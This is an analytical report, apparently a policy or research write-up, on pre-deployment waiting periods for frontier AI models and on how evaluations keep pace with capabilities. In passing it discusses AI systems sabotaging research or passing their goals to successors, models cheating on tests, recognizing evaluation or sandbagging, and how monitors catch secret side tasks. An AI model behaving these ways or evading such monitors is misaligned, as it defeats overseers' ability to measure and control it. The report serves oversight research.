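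The true delay would probably be even shorter, because research continues during each wait. If each generation made research 50% faster, each 14-day wait would delay progress by less than five days, and six waits would delay it by 28 days in total. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is also less than half of Häggström's figure. These estimates strengthen the objection that a 14-day wait achieves very little.

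But Häggström argues mainly on moral grounds that a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, even if its competitors won't. Anthropic could also stop, so on this view it is not enough for a 14-day wait to be better than no wait.

Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Parekh reports that Amodei also thinks even six weeks is a lot in this race, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Someone who accepts those claims could still want a much longer wait if it applied to every company. Amodei recommends that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days but has committed Anthropic to only 14. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies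 to balance safety against investors' demands for competitive models.

Lifland welcomes both waits but wants a longer one. Even 14 days would have a noticeable effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, and it would give the company practice in following such a rule. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

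The value of a wait also depends largely on what staff do during it. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, so it is enough for an outside group to run a few tests, but it is only half of the 20 business days (four weeks) in the EU's code of practice. A 60-day wait would leave time for those tests and some repairs.

Extra time can be useful even when it hardly changes a forecast. Amodei says Anthropic's pretraining delay helped the company assign more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These benefits may be greater than a delay of two or three days would suggest.

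According to Lifland and colleagues, another benefit of the nine-month rule is that it would delay the point when the AI systems doing research can sabotage that research or train the next model to share their goals. A short wait gives less protection, because a model with these abilities could start work on its successor within weeks.

### Which models would have to wait

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that nobody has settled what slowing AI would mean in practice. Unless someone soon defines it and works out how to enforce it, policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed version. One of the hardest parts of designing a waiting period is deciding which models it covers.

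Under both Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's rule, a model has to wait only if it is a significant enough advance. A developer might therefore avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose a rule covers any model that scores at least 5 points higher than its predecessor on a capability index. A developer could release ten models to its researchers, each 2 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting.

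annawang's version compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait. In the same example, the third 2-point step would bring the total to 6 points, and that model would have to wait. The rule also covers a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable. Developers that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty, and models below a minimum level of capability would not have to wait at all.

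Even with a fixed comparison, a high threshold could make the rule much weaker. If the index rises by 30 points a year, a 5-point threshold allows two months of progress. A developer could use models up to two months ahead of the last one that had waited, which might cancel most of the effect of a 60-day wait. Applying the rule to whole model families would help, but the developer might start a new family sooner to avoid it. Lifland's calculated delays would therefore be too long for a rule that exempts small improvements.

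The phrase "advances the frontier" is also ambiguous, because the frontier could be the best model the same company has trained or the best model from any company. In the second case, a company that was behind could use each of its new models in research immediately until it caught up.

The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A set of tests that the previous model had already mastered could not show how far the new one had advanced.

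In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing models by how well they predict text, a measure that does not depend on any particular set of tasks. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if p is 50% and about 0.11 if p is 90%. Perplexity expresses the same result on a different scale.

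Pachocki wants to use such measurements to set common limits rather than waiting periods. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A waiting-period law could use the same measure to decide which models have to wait.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he says it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which other parts of the system would need to make up for.

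Pretraining loss also does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A developer could make an existing model much better at AI research with several more months of reinforcement learning, and a trigger based on loss alone would miss the improvement. Using both loss and tests of research ability would be better, but it would bring back the difficulty of measuring research ability.

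Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, because their models can split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. Their average losses are 0.69 and 0.50, so the second model looks more capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, as long as both companies used the same passage. The problem is smaller when a company compares a new model only with its own earlier ones, unless it has changed how it splits text.

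Regulators could instead base the trigger on training compute, which is easier to define. But better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold could miss real advances. A much lower threshold would cover more models that aren't advances.

### What happens during the wait

The proposals let training continue during the wait, and the delay equation behind the forecasts already assumes that it does. But continued training can make the safety testing less useful. If a developer trains a model for another 60 days while testers study an early checkpoint, the testers may finish with good evidence about an outdated model. Under annawang's rule, the newer checkpoint has a different hash and needs its own wait, so the developer can either use the older one first or wait longer for the better one.

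A rule that starts the waiting period at the end of training has a different weakness, because a company can choose what to call the end. It might start the waiting period after the main run and then spend two weeks on what it calls minor adjustments. If those adjustments made the model much better at research, the company could use the improved version as soon as it was finished. Auditors would need to decide how much a company could change a model before the waiting period had to restart.

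It can also be hard to separate training a model from using it to improve another. Under annawang's rule, a model's learning from its own attempts during reinforcement learning counts as further training. But if the developer saved the best attempts and trained the next model on them, it would be using the first model to build its successor before the wait had ended. A good rule would have to cover the model's outputs as well as researchers' direct use of it.

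Anthropic's exception for safety work creates a similar problem. A new model might improve the software that checks for cheating in reinforcement learning. This would make training safer, but it could also make the next model more capable, because more of its training would reward real success. Anthropic's rule covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it seems to allow this work. Dean and Larsen's stricter definition counts any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. A waiting period that used their definition would close the loophole but also block a good deal of useful safety work.

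### How outsiders could check

A hash lets an auditor confirm when a developer filed a checkpoint and whether a model in use has the same weights. It does not show whether someone used the checkpoint in secret, or whether the developer has another model that it never filed. To check for either, auditors would also need records of which models ran on the developer's chips and what those models did.

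Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would provide much of this. For each job, the company would record details such as the user, model, time and GPU-hours. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and an independent auditor would verify the results. Dean and Larsen argue that nearly every plan to slow AI would benefit from such records, because without them a company could obey a rule on most of its chips and hide or misreport what it did on the rest. They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases.

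Anthropic has started to publish some relevant figures. It proposes measuring how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. These evaluators could question staff and examine records when a use of a new model looked like capability research.

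Competitors and the public would still have to rely on what the evaluators were allowed to report, and Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment. To verify a waiting period, evaluators could publish less sensitive facts, such as the date each model finished training, the date researchers first used it, and any exceptions. Outsiders could then check whether a company had kept its promise without learning how it trained the model.

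## Whether testing gets slower as models improve

A waiting period of 14 or 60 days is fixed, but the work testers have to do in that time changes with each new generation of models. Once models do well on existing tests, testers need harder ones, which can take months to build. Meanwhile, AI systems are doing more of the work of running tests and checking results. Running tests on a new model usually still takes days or weeks, but building a test that the model can't easily pass is becoming the slower part.

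### When models outgrow a test

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, based on an early version it had for a limited time in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. At that rate, METR's range for this one model spans nearly ten months of progress.

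The range was so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Testers learn most from tasks that a model solves about half the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's measurements, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and 94% of those that take between 16 minutes and about an hour. Those results give almost no information about the model's upper limit. METR had enlarged its collection in January 2026, but this only raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

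With so few informative tasks, the choice of statistical method matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its analysis lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress. METR's data are therefore better for tracking how fast models improve than for deciding whether a model has reached a particular level, and many safety rules depend on that decision.

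The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

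In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which extended the range METR could measure. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

New tasks also change the results for old models. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Each time testers replace an outdated test, they need to score some older models on the new one. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of a change in results comes from the new model and how much from the new test.

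### Calibrating long tasks against people

To measure a time horizon, testers need to know how long each task takes a skilled person. METR usually pays professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. In reply to the critique, METR staff wrote that collecting an incomplete set of human times for two groups of tasks took several researcher-years. They expect collecting these times to get exponentially harder as tasks get longer. The results will also become less realistic, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained.

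Suppose testers want 20 tasks that each take a month, and three people to attempt each one. That makes 60 attempts of about 160 working hours each, or 9,600 hours of expert work. One person would need five years, 20 people three months, and 60 people one month. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, wages would total $960,000. If half of the attempts failed and the testers wanted three successes per task, they would need about 120 attempts and twice the money.

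The table repeats this calculation for other task lengths. The last column assumes that models' time horizon was one working week in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and that it keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Length of each task | Expert hours for 60 attempts | Shortest time to calibrate | When models' time horizon reaches this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2,400 | One week | September 2026 |
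| One month | 9,600 | One month | 7 months later |
| Four months | 38,400 | Four months | 14 months later |
| One year | 115,200 | One year | 20 months later |

On this trend, the expert hours needed to calibrate tasks at the models' limit rise about tenfold a year. Testers can hire more people to supply some of those hours, but this doesn't shorten one person's attempt at a four-month task. By the time models reached such tasks, a single human attempt would take longer than the next doubling of the models' time horizon. METR's Joel Becker (2025) raised the same difficulty in a talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*. He expected longer tasks to remain feasible in the near term but to become increasingly hard to build over the following two or three years.

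Testers can avoid some of this work by estimating task difficulty. METR already uses expert estimates for tasks without reliable human times, and its staff mention training AI judges to rate difficulty, which would make human attempts unnecessary. But many of the replacement measures would not be in human hours, so METR might know that AI made researchers ten times faster without knowing whether the AI's time horizon was above 200 hours.

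Some tests don't need to be calibrated against how long the tasks take people. A research team comparing two training methods, for example, only needs to know which model scored higher. Human times matter more when someone has to decide whether a model is too capable to use or release with its current safeguards.

### A hard test that models passed on first use

In 2026, models became too capable for several cybersecurity tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) to measure. Some of AISI's tests are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

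AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked on it with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved the cyber range the first time AISI used it. AISI reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company might have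 been harder to break into.

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. In February it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have more than doubled while AISI was building the range.

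METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks in which a model rebuilds existing software. METR staff say that models seem to have partly mastered the tasks before the benchmark was finished.

A test that models always pass can still show that a dangerous ability exists. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and it didn't need a harder test to conclude this. But Zero Energy can't measure how much more capable the next model is.

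Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. FrontierCyber, a test from the security company Irregular, measures whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Two more gains of that size would bring the score on the Hard challenges to 83%.

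### How long a hard test takes to run

A test made of month-long tasks does not take a month to run, because the month is how long a person would need. It measures the tasks' difficulty, and an agent may finish them much sooner. On tasks that agents complete, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In an extreme case reported by Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve an AISI task that could take a human expert about 12 hours, which is roughly 70 times faster.

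Failed runs can take longer than successful ones. Becker says that successful agents tend to finish fairly early, while one that is stuck may continue until it reaches the limit on time or text. Lower limits would save time, but AISI found that raising the limit on compute changes how capable a model appears, so a short test may miss what the model could do for a user who let it run longer.

Harder tests take longer to run, but newer models also work faster. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours on Zero Energy, at a cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, released about 11 weeks later, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so it was 2.8 times as fast. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of only about 1.6 in 11 weeks. One comparison on one network is weak evidence, but it suggests that running times need not rise with task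 length.

Running the tasks is a small part of METR's schedule. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes about a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to set up access to the model, learn how it behaves and choose suitable software for it to work with. They often have to restart runs because the equipment fails or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, several people review suspicious runs and decide the final scores.

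If an evaluation takes ten working days and the runs take one of them, infinitely fast agents would save only that day. Doing the other nine days of work five times faster would cut the total to just under three days. METR says it is working on speeding up the process. Because its capacity is limited, some models wait a long time for a measurement or never get one.

Two changes in the models tend to make testing slower. Models may cheat on tests or recognize that they are being tested, so testers have to spend more time checking the results. And as models misbehave less often, testers need more runs to catch the remaining cases, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra.

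### Starting earlier and stopping sooner

Developers can shorten the wait after training by testing checkpoints while training continues. Suppose a model takes 90 days to train and ten days to test. If testers start with the checkpoint from day 80, they have results when training ends. If they then repeat only the most important tests on the finished model, and this takes two days, the wait falls from ten days to two.

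Repeating the tests matters because models can change between checkpoints. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few attempts, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two were equally good. But according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. A developer that had tested only the earlier checkpoint could have missed that ability.

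Testing during training also saves less time as training gets shorter. If better algorithms cut a training run to one week, a two-week evaluation would still be unfinished when the run ended, even if testers began with the first checkpoint.

Evaluators can also save effort by stopping once the answer is clear. AISI has published a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test only where the results are still too uncertain. If AISI had wanted to know only whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy at least half the time, five straight successes would have been enough, because a model with a lower success rate would succeed five times in a row less than about 3% of the time. At the median cost, the other seven runs came to nearly $1,200. If all 12 ran at once, though, leaving out seven would save money but hardly any time.

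Falling prices help in a similar way. In a talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. At that rate, a test that costs $100,000 with today's best model would cost about $110 to $11,000 next year with a model that performed equally well.

But testers mostly need to examine the newest model, and Cottier notes that recent models do better when people spend more money running them. Testing new abilities thoroughly and on time might therefore cost millions of dollars a year. Cottier argues that this is worth paying, because abilities that are expensive today soon become cheap enough for many people to use. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that in 2026 AISI found that the best freely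 downloadable models matched closed ones from four to five months earlier on 70 cyber tasks. Testers who take five months to build a test may learn about a dangerous ability only after it has become widely available.

As models get cheaper, they become more useful to testers. Reading 1,000 agent runs may not require the newest model, and last year's best model now costs much less to use.

### How much AI speeds up testing

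AI already runs tests and does much of the grading, but there is little public evidence of how much time this saves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase reflects new training techniques as well as automated red-teaming, and OpenAI does not say how many days or staff hours the automated red-teaming saved.

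Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did a year's worth of manual penetration testing in three weeks, which is about 17 times faster. Penetration testing means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses. But the models were testing ordinary software, where a tester can often confirm a flaw by exploiting it, and it is much harder to confirm whether an AI model has bad intentions.

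AI has so far been less useful for designing tests. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits with their poor results on judging safety research proposals. If models stay weak at design, AI will shorten the days spent running and reviewing tests but not the months spent building them.

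That could change quickly. Over about two months of releases, models went from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time, and a model that can rebuild a large program could presumably also build a simulated network. People would still need to decide what the test should measure and check that it does.

### When AI tests AI

If AI systems do the testing, someone has to test whether those systems are reliable. METR faced this problem on a small scale when it used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). That conclusion depends on how reliable the AI reviewer was, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

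People can check an AI reviewer by examining a random sample of its decisions. Suppose the reviewer approves 1,000 runs, and people check 100 of them and find no mistakes. They can then be about 95% sure that the reviewer was wrong in fewer than 3% of cases, so up to 30 of the 1,000 runs could still be bad. To lower that limit to 0.3%, they would have to check about 1,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about a month, so demanding a very reliable reviewer can use up much of the time that automation saved.

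This works only if people can recognize mistakes. They can confirm that an agent reached a protected file, but they may not be able to tell whether a long argument about a model's safety is sound. AISI has released a tool called Transect to help people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record. Such tools reduce how much people have to read, but people still have to judge the work themselves.

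A developer could instead use an older, thoroughly tested model as the reviewer. It would be easier to trust, but it might miss problems in a much more capable model. In METR's tests of how well one model notices another secretly working on a second task, accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models (*February 2026 progress report*, 2026). If each generation brings a larger jump in capability, a well-tested reviewer will fall behind sooner.

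Using the newest model as the reviewer closes that gap but adds work to the wait, because people have to test the reviewer before relying on its results. The reviewer and the model it reviews may also share weaknesses if they come from the same developer and had similar training. But testing the reviewer doesn't always have to delay research, because people could test one reviewer carefully and use it for several models, as long as those models don't become too much more capable than the reviewer.

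### Longer waits or weaker tests

The waiting time for each model will probably not grow much. METR spends most of its one to two weeks on work that AI could at least partly do, and the runs may get faster. Tests are more likely to become less informative than to take longer, because developers can go ahead without a test that nobody has built. Outside testing before release already suggests this, since testing windows are mostly short and have shown no steady trend since 2024.

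Starting earlier would help, but testers would have to design tests for much longer tasks than current models can do. If a test takes five months to build and time horizons double every 3.6 months, models will be able to do tasks about 2.6 times as long by the time the test is ready. To stay useful for another year, the test would need tasks about 26 times as long as models can do today. If today's horizon is one week, those tasks would take a person about six months. Testers would also struggle to check such a test in advance, because if every model fails a task, they can't easily tell whether the task is too hard or broken.

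Developers also can't rely as much on showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Becker explains that this argument weakens as models succeed more often. If a model completed very demanding tasks 90% of the time, its failures would offer little reassurance, and the developer would have to depend more on other evidence, such as proof that its safeguards work.

Becker suggests measuring the longest dangerous task a model can complete while other models closely monitor it. In a hypothetical example, a model that could manage a 40-hour task unmonitored might manage only a two-hour task without being caught. Testers could calibrate two-hour tasks against people in an afternoon, which would make testing quick again. But the result would depend on the monitors, and a developer would learn little from it about what the model could do if the monitors failed.
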